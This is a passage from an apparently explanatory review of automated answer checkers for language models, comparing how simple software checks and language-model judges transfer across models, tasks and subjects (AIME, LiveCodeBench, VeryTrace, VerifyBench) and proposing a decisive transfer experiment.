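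The checks were developed using GPT-4.1's answers and then applied unchanged to answers from Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite. The table gives the F1 of checks written by two of the five language models tried, before and after the search.

| Benchmark | GPT-5.4's checks on GPT-4.1 answers | GPT-5.4's checks on Gemini answers | Gemini 3.1 Pro's checks on GPT-4.1 answers | Gemini 3.1 Pro's checks on Gemini answers |
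|---|---|---|---|---|
| AIME (competition maths) | 38.8 → 80.1 | 50.1 → 74.8 | 46.7 → 62.5 | 66.1 → 77.3 |
| LiveCodeBench (programming) | 47.4 → 79.6 | 43.9 → 78.7 | 38.6 → 64.0 | 41.2 → 58.8 |
| ComplexFuncBench (using software functions) | 30.1 → 85.1 | 49.7 → 49.7 | 55.6 → 96.4 | 23.7 → 74.3 |
| IFBench (following instructions) | 28.5 → 42.6 | 25.1 → 37.1 | 29.4 → 81.5 | 25.1 → 79.5 |

Five language models and four benchmarks give 20 cases of transfer to Gemini's answers. The search improved F1 in 16, left it unchanged in three and lowered it by 3.6 points in one. Checks can therefore often still work when the model they check changes.

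The size of the gains is harder to interpret, because some of the initial sets seem to have rejected every answer. GPT-4.1 got 36.7% of the AIME problems right, so a checker that rejected every answer would have an F1 of 77.6 for the wrong answers and 0 for the right ones, an average of 38.8. Three of the five language models had exactly this initial score. The same calculation for ComplexFuncBench gives 27.7, which matches two more initial scores.

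This also makes the failed transfers less informative. Three of the four were on ComplexFuncBench, where a score of 49.7 matches what a checker would get by giving every answer the same verdict, if all but about three of Gemini's 240 answers had the same label. With so few exceptions, neither the failures nor Gemini 3.1 Pro's large gain on that benchmark proves much. The fourth failure was on LiveCodeBench, with checks by Claude Haiku 4.5. The search had not improved those checks on GPT-4.1's answers either.

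These results don't test transfer between *tasks*, because Gemini answered the same questions as GPT-4.1. Some of the checks clearly would not transfer. For example, the best set for ComplexFuncBench looks for words such as "taxi" in the user's request and then requires a successful call to a taxi-search function, so it would have nothing to test in a maths problem.

The best checks for AIME also depend on a language model, which fills in several fields before the Python code runs. One of these fields is a "reference answer" that the final answer must match. If the field contains the known solution, the check can't be used on a problem that nobody has solved. If the language model has to work out the solution, it is doing most of the verification.

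The checks can still be useful within a task. When Pezeshkpour and Hruschka let GPT-4.1 run them on its draft answers, its accuracy rose by 17 points on IFBench, where many instructions concern the form of the answer, and by 1.6 to 6.6 points on the other three benchmarks, including AIME, where the gain amounts to four of the 60 problems.

### Checks that need no training for a new field

A checker that needs no fitting can avoid the problem of transferring a fitted model. *VeryTrace* (Zhong, Tanriverdi and colleagues, 2026) uses one procedure for maths, robot planning and family relationships, without training on any of them. A language model lists the facts and constraints in the question without seeing the answer. It then rewrites the answer's reasoning as a series of small steps in a fixed format. Ordinary software repeats the calculations, checks that each step uses only earlier results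 and tests the constraints that it can evaluate, such as "the robot never enters this square". A language model judges the rest. If the procedure finds an error, the original model can try up to five times to correct its answer.

The table gives the results for Qwen3-Next-80B-A3B-Thinking, which both answered the questions and served as the language model in the checker. Chain-of-Verification is an earlier method in which the model writes questions to check its own answer.

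| | AIME 2025 | Robot planning | Family relationships |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy without checking | 83.3% | 60.3% | 36.0% |
| Accuracy with Chain-of-Verification | 86.7% | 70.0% | 70.3% |
| Accuracy with VeryTrace | 90.0% | 89.3% | 70.0% |
| Calculation checks done by ordinary software | 80.7% | 62–71% | 2.8% |
| Constraint checks done by ordinary software | 10.8% | 36–43% | 0.8% |

The procedure works in all three fields, but its simple software checks do not. For family relationships, the language model does nearly all the checking, and VeryTrace does no better than Chain-of-Verification. Robot planning provides the best evidence for the software checks, because a grid position is easy to calculate and compare. When Zhong and colleagues replaced those checks with more language-model judgments, success fell from 82% to 77% on the largest maps but rose from 98% to 99% on the smallest.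 On AIME, the procedure solved only two more of the 30 problems than the model did without checking.

The fields were also not entirely new to the designers. The instructions for extracting facts include a robot at position (0, 0) as an example.

On a separate set of school maths solutions, VeryTrace accepted 9.7% of the wrong ones and rejected 11.4% of the right ones. Those are good rates for a checker with no training on the task, but if 1% of solutions were wrong, only about 7% of the rejected ones would contain an error.

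Ordinary software can also work correctly but check the wrong thing if the language model mistranslates the reasoning. *Grading the Graders* (Yin, 2026) describes a checker that passed all 42 of its unit tests but failed in use because the language model under test gave it the wrong subproblems. Zhong and colleagues reduce this risk by extracting the facts before the language model has access to the answer. This raised accuracy on AIME and planning compared with doing everything in one pass, but lowered it slightly on family relationships.

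### Deep checkers also vary by subject

A drop in a simple checker's performance on a new task is a disadvantage only if a deep checker's performance would drop less. *VerifyBench* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2025) measures how well language models judge answers to about 4,000 advanced questions in four sciences. These checkers receive the correct answer, so they mainly have to recognise whether the answer they are judging means the same thing.

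Even with this help, their accuracy varies widely between subjects. xVerify-9B-C, a language model trained for this job, judged 96% of chemistry answers correctly but 83% of mathematics answers, and it accepted only 54% of the correct mathematics answers. Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct, a general-purpose model, ranged from 55% in biology to 91% in physics. These gaps don't measure transfer alone, because subjects also differ in how many ways a correct answer can be written. But they show that making a checker larger doesn't guarantee that it will work equally well in every subject.

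### A test that would settle the question

Zhao and colleagues came closest to a decisive experiment with their six transfers between tasks, but they didn't train a deep checker on the same examples and test it on the same new tasks. A better experiment would start with labelled errors from a few tasks, such as arithmetic, programming and planning. One team would use these errors to build a simple checker, and another would use them to train a deep one. Both teams would freeze their features, weights and alarm thresholds before anyone chose the test tasks.

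The thresholds matter because the AUC measures only how well a checker ranks outputs. Suppose a checker gives wrong steps an average suspicion score of 0.6 and correct steps 0.3, and flags any step that scores above 0.5. If every score rises by 0.3 on a new task, the ranking stays the same, but the checker flags most of the correct steps. The experiment should therefore report, for each task, the share of wrong outputs flagged and the share of correct outputs flagged.

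A transfer test would also need about 200 faults per task to give researchers roughly an 80% chance of detecting a difference between a checker that catches 90% of them and one that catches 80%. At the error rate in Zhao and colleagues' true-or-false task, collecting 200 natural faults would take about 100,000 reasoning steps. Researchers could save time by inserting faults artificially, but a checker might learn to recognise the insertion method, which is the kind of shortcut that Trustee looks for.
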